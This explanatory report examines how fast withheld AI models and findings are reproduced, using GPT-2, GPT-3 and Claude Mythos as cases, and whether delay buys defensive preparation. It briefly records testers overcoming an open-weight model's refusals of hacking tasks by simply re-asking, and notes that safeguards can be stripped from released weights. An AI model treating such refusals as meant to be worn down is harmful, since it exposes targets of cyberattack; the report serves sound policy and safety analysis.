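# How quickly withheld AI capabilities are reproduced, and whether delay buys useful preparation time

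## What is withheld, and how the time to reproduction is counted

AI companies usually sell or publish what they make, but occasionally one holds something back because it fears how others would use it. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a program that writes text, and Anthropic did it in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A withheld capability, in this sense, is something an AI system can do, or has found, that its developer deliberately keeps from general use.

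How much withholding a model helps depends on how quickly others reproduce its capabilities, since the developer rarely expects to remain the only one with them. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Willison, 2026), and it gave the model to selected partners so that the software industry could prepare. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues similarly in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a handful of laboratories. A lot of repair work can be done if others need a year to catch up, but almost none if they need only two weeks, in which case the developer has given up sales, and the public the benefits of the model, for very little.

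The time to reproduction is therefore worth measuring, but it can vary widely for a single case, depending on what the developer held back, when the count starts and whose successful reproduction ends it.

### Models, weights and access

A current AI model is a very large formula whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers run the model on huge amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its predictions. Training is the expensive part. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Ben Cottier published by Rethink Priorities, estimates that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, or about $49 million with trial runs included. Once training ends, the weights are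 a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model without repeating the training. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

The main difference between closed and open-weight models, for misuse, is who holds the weights. A closed model runs only on machines its developer controls, and customers reach it over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, tighten safeguards and withdraw the model, but publishing the weights permanently removes these controls. Users can then strip out the safeguards and share copies that nobody can recall. The safeguards may also be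 weak to begin with. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers responded by asking again a few times.

Most leading companies withhold the weights and sell access. A more cautious developer also limits access to a few chosen users or its own staff. It can also keep secret the training data, the training code, and the method, meaning the ideas and settings that made the training work. Some of these restrictions are meant to be temporary. For example, OpenAI published smaller versions of GPT-2 first and the largest one later, which it called a staged release.

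Developers can also withhold a model's findings. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. Such a finding may fit on a few pages, so anyone who obtains or rediscovers it has the dangerous part without needing a comparable model.

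Cottier ranked these items by how much harm their publication could do, with algorithmic insights at the top, then training data, trained models, software tools and training code. Code comes last because withholding it seems to cause only a short delay. Cottier's best guess is that the lack of open training code delayed attempts to copy GPT-3 by two weeks at Meta and by two months at EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective with fewer resources.

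### What gets out anyway

The hardest thing to keep secret is that the capability exists. Before GPT-3, Google and its sister company DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips to build something like it. According to Cottier, they lacked the insight that such models would be so useful and that the gains from making them larger were so predictable. They got that insight from GPT-3, and both then built their own models. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up the spread of such models, ahead of donated computing power and open-source tools. He guesses that if OpenAI had not published its GPT-3 paper and the research on scale behind it, another six months would have passed before anyone else made the discovery, with a 90% range of one to eighteen months. This is one researcher's judgement and the range is wide, but it suggests that keeping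 the result secret can be worth more than withholding the code.

Keeping a model's existence secret is difficult, however. The existence of Mythos became public on 26 March 2026, twelve days before the official announcement, because Anthropic had left a draft blog post in a publicly searchable data store (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic then voluntarily described the model in detail. Its *System Card* (2026) reports "a striking leap" in benchmark scores. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the card is 244 pages long and was the company's first for a model it was not selling.

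Defenders need the same warning that helps rivals. The joint statement on cryptography gives no methods, but it says that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and that the newer "post-quantum" standards rest on different principles. Without that information nobody would know which systems to replace, but a competent cryptographer can also use it as a hint about where to look.

### Three places to stop the clock

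The *first rival match* is the moment another developer has a comparable system, whether or not it releases it. Outsiders often learn of this late. DeepMind finished Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but didn't announce it until December 2021. Anyone using public dates would have counted nineteen months. After a rival match, the original developer no longer decides alone how long the capability is withheld, but the capability may still stay out of dangerous hands, since the rival may be just as careful.

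With the *first open-weight match*, anyone can download and run a comparable model, and no developer can take the capability back. Some developers, however, release weights only to certain people. In May 2022, Meta offered the weights of OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, only to researchers it approved, a group Cottier estimates at hundreds to thousands of people. In mid-November 2022, more than 29 months after GPT-3, he was still 90% confident that no clearly better model was available for anyone to download immediately.

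The last end point is the day the capability runs on *ordinary hardware*, such as a single gaming card. A downloaded model can only run on a machine with enough memory to hold it. At two bytes per parameter, a model of GPT-3's size fills 350 gigabytes, while a top gaming card in 2026 has 32. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in August 2025 that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models equal to the best from six to twelve months earlier. It cautioned that makers of small models often tune them to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Osman (2026) gave a more recent and slower forecast in *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk in favour of running AI on one's own machines, expecting the abilities of GLM-5.2, a large Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, to fit on one gaming card in roughly 18 months.

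This end point matters less for attackers with some money and skill, who need not wait until a model can run on a home machine. Cottier estimated that running BLOOM, an open model about as large as GPT-3, for a day would cost about $240 in computing and produce 150 million words, though setting it up would require a very good computer science graduate and three months' effort. For such attackers, a home machine mainly removes the need to rent chips from a company that might notice.

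All three end points concern a fixed level of capability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner separates "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". Reaching the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date, gets more expensive every year, while reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Toner thinks a capability that requires a world-class computing cluster often requires only a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. The ability to help a novice attack a power grid, for example, is a fixed level that stays dangerous after the frontier has moved on, and to keep it out of reach a government would have to control smaller and smaller machines.

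### Where to start it

The developer's lead begins when training ends, or even earlier, when a half-trained model first shows the ability, but companies seldom publish that date. The *replication interval* therefore runs from the announcement of a withheld capability until someone else has it. The announcement is easier to date, and it is when most rivals learn that the capability is possible. For defenders, the useful date may be the limited release, when selected users get access and can begin to look for flaws. Anthropic announced Mythos and began its limited release on the same day, 7 April 2026, but its own staff had used an early version since 24 February. General release is a separate event. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) dates the first public model of that class, with safeguards against hacking, to 9 June.

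An invented case shows how much the choice of start and end dates matters. Lab A finishes training a model on 1 January. On 1 March it announces that the model can break into well-defended networks and will not be released publicly. Lab B announces a model with the same scores on 15 March, and a group of security firms receives access to Lab A's model on 1 April. A third company publishes the weights of an equally strong model on 1 August. By 1 March of the following year, a model of that strength runs on a gaming graphics card.

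| End point | From end of training | From announcement | From limited release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival announces a match | 2½ months | 2 weeks | already past |
| Open-weight match | 7 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| Ordinary hardware | 14 months | 12 months | 11 months |

Lab A's lead lasted two weeks, five months or a year, depending on how it is counted. The security firms had no head start on Lab B, but they had four months before everybody could download the capability. If Lab B turned out to have finished its own training on 20 February, nine days before Lab A's announcement, the interval from the announcement to the first rival match would be negative.

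That last possibility is plausible. Anthropic and OpenAI made their cryptographic discoveries separately and have not published exact dates, so outsiders cannot calculate the time between them. Outsiders know only that both companies had such findings before the public heard of either.

### Reproducing a model and matching a capability

A lab can match a model's capabilities by any route, but reproducing the model means following its recipe at the same size. Under Cottier's strict definition of replication, a developer must train a new model from scratch with an identical architecture, and its performance must differ by no more than 2% on the same benchmarks. OPT-175B barely qualified as a replication of GPT-3, averaging about 2% worse over fourteen benchmarks, and Cottier acknowledges that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. By this standard, GPT-3 was not reproduced for 23 months, although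 DeepMind had matched its capabilities with Gopher after seven months. Cottier calls the usual route to matching a capability incremental research, in which a developer changes an existing method slightly and gets a comparable or better model. Two developers can also reach the same result independently, which Cottier calls multiple discovery.

An attacker does not care whether a model shares an architecture with the withheld one, so when the concern is misuse, the replication interval, despite its name, ends with a match by any route. Reproduction is the right measure of how well a company protects its recipe. Stealing the weights would also end the interval, although Cottier left leaks and espionage out of his study because they did not seem to have played a part.

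Whether one model has matched another depends on the test, so an interval is hard to interpret without knowing who caught up and on which test. When AISI compared GLM-5.2 with older closed models on 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself, GLM-5.2 only reached the level of a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has fewer of them. But a long attack on a network is closer to what defenders fear than a set of short exercises, so the shorter figure should not simply replace the longer one.

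### Preparation and postponement

Even an accurate measurement of the interval doesn't show whether the delay reduced harm. *Preparation* is defensive work, done during the delay, that lowers the harm once the capability spreads. *Postponement* is a delay that only makes the same harm happen later.

Toner calls the period between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide spread the "adaptation buffer". Her examples of how to use it include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building new defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers them as a sketch and disclaims expertise in cybersecurity and biosecurity. She also points out that the buffer can be extended at both ends. Restrictions delay wide access, and a good forecast lets defenders start before the capability is complete, which would put the useful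 starting point before every date in the table.

Whether a delay is long enough depends on how long the defensive work takes. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace their own vulnerable cryptography several years from now, but they have moved that work up to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier. If someone else finds the same weaknesses in 2028, both companies will be prepared. The delay will only have postponed the losses of an organisation that had the same warning but has replaced nothing by then.

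## GPT-2 in 2019: the model, its reproductions and the use made of the delay

Discussions of withheld AI models usually begin with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. Given a sentence or two, the model could continue for a page in the same style. It also beat earlier records on several language benchmarks without any training on those tasks. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI called the delay in releasing the model an experiment and reported on it along the way.

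The quality of GPT-2's writing varied. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that getting a good sample took a few tries. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects that came up often in the training data, such as Brexit. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

### Four sizes in nine months

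OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes. On 14 February 2019 it published only the smallest, which has 124 million parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in the full model. It released the larger versions over the next nine months.

| 2019 | Model released | What OpenAI published around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
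| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes and a baseline for detecting them |
| August | 774 million | A legal agreement for sharing models with partners, and a report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

Texts from 2019 often call the two smaller models "117M" and "345M" because OpenAI had miscounted their parameters. It later acknowledged the error in the notes to its public code repository, *gpt-2*.

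In February OpenAI held back the larger models' weights, the training data and the training code, but it disclosed most of the method. GPT-2 was an enlarged version of an earlier OpenAI model, with more than ten times the parameters and ten times the data. OpenAI explained in a footnote that the data came from pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to in posts with at least three approval points. Anyone able to train such a model therefore knew roughly what to build and that it worked.

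OpenAI said it withheld the rest because the model could be misused to write misleading news articles, impersonate people, automate abuse on social media, and produce spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). As a demonstration, its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, which means they trained it further on just those reviews, and it could then write reviews with a chosen star rating.

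OpenAI did not expect to prevent copying. It wrote that some researchers could already reproduce the model, and that its strategy would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field more time for discussion. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University survey, describes the aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

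OpenAI published no estimate of how much time that would take. The February announcement promised only a further public discussion in six months. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), OpenAI moved to a staged release only in May. By then other groups' progress was already affecting its decisions. One of its reasons for publishing the 355M model was that many others could probably train something similar.

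The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported a largely negative reaction from academics in the field. Many thought that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to get publicity. Outsiders can't settle what OpenAI's motives were, but it became clear within months whether others could easily build the same thing.

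### How two students copied it

In August 2019, shortly after the 774M release, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model called OpenGPT-2. The students had no previous experience in language modelling, but their co-authors, Ellie Pavlick and Stefanie Tellex, were professors at Brown, and Pavlick specialises in language. Their write-up, *OpenGPT-2*, describes the work in enough detail to follow step by step.

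The students started with the code for Grover, a model in the style of GPT-2 that writes news articles. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, had announced Grover in May. The students changed its code to train a model on GPT-2's task, plain next-word prediction. They kept nearly the same hyperparameters, which are the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how strongly each batch of text may change the weights. Bad choices of these settings can ruin an expensive training run.

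Next they had to rebuild the training data, which OpenAI had not released. They collected every link with more than three up-votes from a public archive of Reddit posts, then dropped links that led directly to videos, PDFs and other files without usable text. They removed Wikipedia because several benchmarks use its articles, and training on those articles would inflate the model's scores. Free software then extracted the text from each page and discarded whatever was not in English.

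Popular articles appear on the web in many near-identical copies, so the students filtered out duplicates to avoid training the model repeatedly on the same text. They broke each document into runs of five words and applied locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar documents similar fingerprints and avoids the need to compare every pair. They removed documents whose similarity score exceeded 0.5, along with documents shorter than 128 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. They split the text into tokens with a tool that OpenAI had published with its small models, so part of what they used to make the copy came from the staged release itself.

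The training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google donated the computing through a programme for researchers. That price covers one run with finished code, so failed attempts would have cost extra, though slower hardware would have been cheaper. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate of about $43,000 for OpenAI's own run, and by January 2026 a better-scoring model cost about $73 to train. $50,000 was not much of an obstacle for a government or a well-funded propaganda outfit.

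How good was the copy? Gokaslan and colleagues judged it by perplexity, the standard measure of next-word prediction. The tester shows the model a text it has not seen, one word at a time, and records the probability $p_i$ that it gave to each word that actually came next. Over a text of $N$ words,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20. The full GPT-2 scored 17.48 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and 35.76 on the Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text.

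The students reported "similar perplexities over most datasets", which implies that the scores were not similar on some. They gave no results for answering questions, translating or summarising, all of which OpenAI had advertised. So the copy was about as good as GPT-2 at predicting text and probably about as good at producing it, which was the ability that worried OpenAI. It is unclear whether the copy would pass Cottier's 2% test for a strict replication.

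The students' training data also differed from OpenAI's. A sample of OpenAI's training documents, released while the students were working, suggested a minimum length of 40 tokens and a maximum of 1,024, whereas the students had set a minimum of 128 and no maximum. They could not tell whether their other filters matched OpenAI's, and several attempts to get details from the GPT-2 researchers failed.

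The rebuilt dataset has remained in use longer than the model. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students*, the students' OpenWebText was the most downloaded of 20,000 open datasets on Hugging Face in early 2023, with a peak of about 1.2 million downloads in one month. Gokaslan attributes this to OpenAI never having released the original.

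### Who had it before August

The first open-weight model to match GPT-2 appeared about six months after GPT-2 was announced. Others had built comparable models sooner but kept them private, so the first rival match took at most about six months.

Grover is the best candidate for an early reproduction of GPT-2. Its largest version had as many parameters as GPT-2, and its developers announced it in May, about three and a half months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. They trained it on news, so it was a narrower model. But fake news was the first misuse OpenAI listed, and OpenAI cited research showing that Grover's articles could be more plausible than propaganda written by people. Grover may not have matched GPT-2 in general ability, but it probably would have been an adequate substitute for someone who wanted to fill a website with false stories.

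In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who a year later helped found EleutherAI, wrote that he had reproduced the full-size GPT-2 and would release the weights on 1 July unless somebody talked him out of it. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimates that he spent 200 hours on the project, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google lent him the expensive part, a cluster of its AI chips that was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. He had never worked with those chips or with this type of model.

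The model turned out to be poor. With OpenAI's help Leahy measured it again and published the comparison in *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model*:

| Perplexity (lower is better) | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | Leahy's copy | Best result before GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 | 39.14 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 | 99 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 | 46.54 |

The last column comes from OpenAI's announcement. Leahy's copy did worse on all three datasets than the best models from before GPT-2, although some of those had an advantage because they were trained on text from the same source as the test. He doubted that his copy was even as dangerous as the 124M version, which anyone could already download. His first results had looked better because of beginner's mistakes, including letting test material into the training data.

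Leahy's model had the right number of parameters, he had at least as much hardware as OpenAI, and his code followed the paper as closely as he could manage. He attributed the gap to differences in his training set-up and hyperparameters, some of which he had to guess because the paper did not give them. He had also replaced OpenAI's optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, with one that needed less memory, and had trained the model on a higher share of long texts. The Brown students avoided much of this guesswork by using Grover's settings. The comparison suggests that the missing training details held back a careful amateur, and that Grover's code removed much of this obstacle even though Grover's developers were withholding their own largest model. However, the students also used different data, and one comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

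In August OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 since February. It did not name them, date their work or say what it counted as a replication. Some of these groups may have had weak models, and Leahy's case shows how easily someone could wrongly believe they had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI could also have missed some replications, because it could only count the groups it talked to and complained that it was often unclear whom to ask at an organisation about unreleased research. The chip company NVIDIA certainly had the means to replicate GPT-2, since by August it had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the original.

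| Who | Known by (2019) | Months after announcement | Evidence of a match | Full-size weights public by the end of August? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover's developers | May | 3½ | Same size, convincing news articles | No |
| Leahy | June | 4 | Same size, much worse perplexities | No |
| More than five groups | August | 6 at most | OpenAI's word, no test given | No, apart from any overlap with the last row |
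| NVIDIA | August | 6 | More than five times the size | No |
| Gokaslan and Cohen | August | 6 | Similar perplexities on most datasets | Yes |

A rival group therefore first matched GPT-2 between three and a half and six months after the announcement, or earlier if one of the unnamed groups was quick. The delay lasted the rest of the six months because others chose not to release their models.

### The restraint of the other groups

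Several groups that could have ended the delay chose not to. The Allen Institute and the University of Washington at first published only the smaller versions of Grover. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided in May not to release a large GPT-2 model and explained its ethical reasons. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, limited the text generator it released in August to 345 million parameters, a size that was already public. None had a contract with OpenAI that required this restraint. OpenAI took it as evidence that coordination between developers is "difficult, but possible".

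Leahy's reasons are the best recorded, and they had little to do with GPT-2 itself. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong forum discussion named after Leahy's own essay, quotes his account at length. Three OpenAI researchers talked with him for about an hour, treated him with respect and told him more about the dangers, but he still wasn't convinced. He changed his mind after talking with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety. He was persuaded that someone will eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers need to be used to respecting one another's safety concerns before then. If they mock or overrule whoever hesitates, each will feel pressure to publish first.

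Others in the same discussion pointed out that withholding the model was a symbolic gesture, since it was weaker than the smallest GPT-2 model available. Leahy thought it might still save someone computing time as a starting point for a better model. Either way, his decision is weak evidence of what he would have done with a model that matched GPT-2 and a larger audience.

Voluntary restraint also fails as soon as one party able to release a model thinks doing so is a good idea, even if all the others disagree. In the LessWrong discussion, this is called the unilateralist's curse, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Suppose six groups have a copy and each independently has an 80% chance of holding it back. The chance that all six do so is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. Gokaslan and Cohen disagreed with holding back. They argued that so many people could reproduce the model that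 one more copy made no difference, and that defenders would gain from having it.

A leak could have cut the delay short, but none happened. OpenAI had begun sharing the two larger models with outside partners in May, and in August it wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, lead author of OpenAI's 2019 report, contrasts GPT-2 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked in 2022, 12 days after its developer opened a hosted version.

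### Detectors and their error rates

The most concrete defence anyone worked on in 2019 was software to tell machine-written text from human writing. OpenAI helped in May by publishing about 250,000 samples of GPT-2's output for each combination of model size and generation setting. It reported that by August the available methods had reached an accuracy in the low to mid 90s. The detector OpenAI released with the full model in November caught about 95% of GPT-2's text. Grover's developers had reported 92% for a detector built from Grover, according to OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

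OpenAI thought that a usable system would need to be more accurate than this, at 99.9% to 99.99%, because most text is written by people. Imagine a website with a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so more than four out of five flags are wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it catches 9,990 machine-written posts and flags 990 human ones, so about one flag in eleven is wrong, which a moderator could work with.

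Attackers could also make detection harder by fine-tuning a model on new material, which OpenAI found lowered the detectors' accuracy. Accuracy also depended heavily on the sampling method, the rule for choosing each next word from the model's probabilities. For instance, one method considers only the forty most likely words, while another allows unlikely ones too. A detector trained on one kind of output does worse on the other, but training on a mixture helped. Text from larger models was harder to detect, and OpenAI expected this to continue.

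Between August and November, the best detection accuracy barely changed. OpenAI did learn that analysing the text alone would not be enough, and it sensibly recommended combining detectors with human judgement, public education and metadata, such as which account posted the text and when. But the delay had not produced a working filter, and none of OpenAI's announcements that year named a website or email provider that had installed one.

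### How convincing the text was, and who misused it

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether readers believed articles written by GPT-2. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person generated the samples and sometimes chose which ones to show, as a propagandist would, so the result reflects the model working with an editor. Only about half of GPT-2's samples were any good even on familiar topics, so the model alone would presumably have done worse.

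In a later Cornell survey, participants gave text from the 355M model an average credibility of 6.07 out of 10, the 774M model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The full model was twice the size of the 774M model but scored only 0.19 points higher, which OpenAI cited as a reason to release it. By this measure, OpenGPT-2 can have added little to the danger, because when the students published it, OpenAI had just released the 774M model, which readers found almost as credible as the full one. OpenAI's own step from 355M to 774M had raised credibility by 0.65 points, more than three times the gain from 774M to the full model.

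Three other partners studied the withheld model under agreements with OpenAI. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing and got usable synthetic propaganda for each ideology. The centre also found that detectors, though inaccurate on this material, could give an expert reasonable suspicion that a text was synthetic. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how detectable the model's text remained after fine-tuning.

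These experiments showed what extremists could do with GPT-2. OpenAI also watched for signs that anyone was doing it. After the February publicity, it saw people discussing misuse in public forums, though most seemed to know little about machine learning. The talk had died down by May. By November OpenAI had found no actual misuse, nor any code or instructions for it, but it acknowledged that it could not see everything and that a determined group could train its own model secretly. Legitimate uses were easier to find, and included code completion, help with grammar, and experimental question-answering for medicine.

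### Cohen's objection and OpenAI's answer

Cohen thought the delay had done harm. He told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large language models are the best tools for recognising text written by the same models. The argument came from Grover's developers, who had found that the best detector of Grover's articles was Grover itself. Keeping a text generator secret does not stop serious attackers from training their own and, if this finding holds generally, it also keeps the best detector of that generator's text secret.

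OpenAI's answer rested partly on the examples of GPT-2's text it had published in May. Researchers need many examples of machine-written text to train a detector, but they don't necessarily need the model that produced them. OpenAI's own best detector supports this, since the company built it by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook that is not a copy of GPT-2, on GPT-2's outputs. (Facebook had used Gokaslan and Cohen's dataset in developing RoBERTa.) OpenAI also pointed to a drawback that Cohen's argument leaves out. Anyone who has a detector can keep revising their text until it passes, so publishing detectors helps some attackers too.

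The sample texts did not cover every way attackers could fine-tune the model, however. Fine-tuned text was harder to detect, so defenders needed fresh examples from models fine-tuned in the same way. Until August, researchers without an agreement could make these only with the smaller public versions. Work on the full model depended on four partners OpenAI had chosen. The Stanford survey warned that partners in such arrangements may soften unflattering findings to keep their early access, and suggested that a neutral board decide who is admitted.

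By November OpenAI partly agreed with Cohen. It said it was releasing the full weights to help people detect GPT-2's outputs, and accepted that its new detector would also help people evade detection. Cohen seems right that outsiders could have studied detection better with the model, but the loss looks modest. Detectors had not become much better by November, even though everyone already had access to the 774M model and OpenGPT-2. The difficulty of the problem limited detectors more than the missing weights did.

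### How much of it was preparation

GPT-2 is a poor test of whether a delay leads to preparation, because so little harm followed. GPT-2's limited usefulness to criminals is a likelier explanation for this than the delay. From late August anyone could download the 774M model or a full-size copy, and more than two months later OpenAI still had no strong evidence of misuse, though that is a short period and private misuse is hard to see. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely once such models wrote more reliably and coherently.

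The delay gave OpenAI better information. In February the company could only guess how credible the text was, but by November it had survey results, evidence on fine-tuning for propaganda and a realistic idea of what detectors could do, which helped it decide when to release the rest. The delay did less for the people who would have had to deal with the fakes, such as newspaper editors and social network staff. They got a warning and some advice but no reliable tool, and the schedule wasn't based on their needs. OpenAI tied the stages to model sizes, and other groups' progress influenced the dates. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that staged releases still have no standard length and that serious research on social effects takes from several weeks to years, so nine months might have been enough for some of that research.

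The lasting results of the delay were mostly practice for later models. OpenAI had a legal agreement that other developers could reuse, and a report recommending that AI organisations set up channels for discussing unreleased work with each other. It discussed publication rules with the Partnership on AI, an industry and research association it belonged to, and testified to the US Congress about synthetic media. Jack Clark, then its policy director, defended the delay on these grounds, telling MIT Technology Review that the field would need many examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that where there were no precedents, someone had to create them.

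Several outsiders accepted that argument but doubted that GPT-2 needed such caution. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought the staged release achieved little for a model so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute and had approved the same approach for Grover, praised the intention but questioned the fanfare. But if a developer practises on a weak model and warns of dangers that fail to appear, people may take its next warning less seriously.

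Clark, by then at Anthropic, returned to the decision in 2024. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him comparing forecasting misuse to betting on financial markets, where a trader can be right about what will happen and still go broke by getting the timing wrong.

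## What decides how long reproduction takes

Matching GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in August 2019 and $73 in January 2026. Falling prices are one of several factors that determine how long reproduction takes, and the only one that a simple formula describes well. The formula works for small groups with fixed budgets. How soon a rich company catches up depends more on what it knows, whom it employs, whether it can train on the original model's answers, and how much progress it had already made on its own.

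### The falling price of training

Suppose that a training run costs *C* on the day of the announcement, and that the price of an equally good model then halves every *h* months. After *t* months the price is

$$C \times 2^{-t/h}.$$

A group with a budget of *B* can afford the run once the price has dropped to *B*. Solving for *t*, and adding *L* months for learning the method, gives a waiting time of

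$$T = h \log_2\left(\frac{C}{B}\right) + L.$$

GPT-2 is a good test case because people keep retraining it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, has published two attempts. The first, from July 2024, cost $672, according to the summary in Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024) and the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* describes the second, which came from nanochat, his small public program for training language models.

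| Date | Who trained it | Machine and time | Cost at rental prices | When the formula puts that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI (Karpathy's estimate) | 32 Google TPU v3 chips, 168 hours | $43,000 | |
| August 2019 | Gokaslan and Cohen | Donated Google computing | about $50,000 | starting point |
| July 2024 | Karpathy | 8 Nvidia H100 chips, 24 hours | $672 | April 2024 |
| January 2026 | Karpathy | 8 Nvidia H100 chips, 3 hours | $73 | September 2026 |

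The last column leaves out *L* and uses a halving time of nine months, which follows from Karpathy's estimate that each year's cost is about 40% of the previous year's. For the 2024 run, $50,000 is 74 times $672, or 2 to the power of 6.2, so the wait is 6.2 times nine months, or 56 months. The formula's estimate is three months early for that run and eight months late for the next. These errors are small over six years, but Karpathy derived his rate from the same history, so the agreement is not an independent test.

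The two runs also had different goals. In 2024 Karpathy reproduced the full-size model, with 1.56 billion parameters. In 2026 he only wanted to beat GPT-2's average score on 22 benchmarks, and he changed the design wherever that saved time. Part of the drop in cost from $672 to $73 therefore comes from matching the capability instead of copying the model. Very little of it comes from cheaper hardware, since both runs used the same kind of machine, whose rent fell only from $28 to $24 an hour. Better software, a better optimiser and cleaner training data cut the running time almost eightfold.

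Hobbyists can now reproduce some models at home. Thomas (2025) trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on a single gaming graphics card in just over 48 hours, and it was almost as good as the original (*Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28*).

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) collects figures for other systems, which suggest a halving time somewhat shorter than nine months. The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing needed for a fixed accuracy at recognising images every nine months. Together, these improvements would halve the price every six and a half months (1/24 + 1/9 halvings a month). Actual prices fit this quite well. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a halving roughly every six months.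 In 2022, the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of its price two years earlier, which implies a halving time of about seven months. All these systems were well behind the frontier by the time they became cheap, and newer kinds of models may follow a different rate.

The wait depends only weakly on the formula's other inputs. Doubling *C* or halving *B* adds one halving time. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about a quarter as much as the whole project, including trial runs, so a group that had to repeat the trials would wait two halving times longer, or about a year and a half.

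However, the wait is long for expensive models. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. A group with $1 million would need the cost to fall a hundredfold, which would take five years at GPT-2's rate and a little over three at the six-month rate. Small groups have seldom had to wait that long, because a richer group published model weights first.

### Why the formula fails for rich rivals

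If a company can already pay the full price, *B* is at least as large as *C*, so the cost term disappears and the formula gives only *L*, the time to learn the method. The formula does not predict when the company will decide to start. Google and DeepMind, for example, could have paid for GPT-3 before OpenAI built it.

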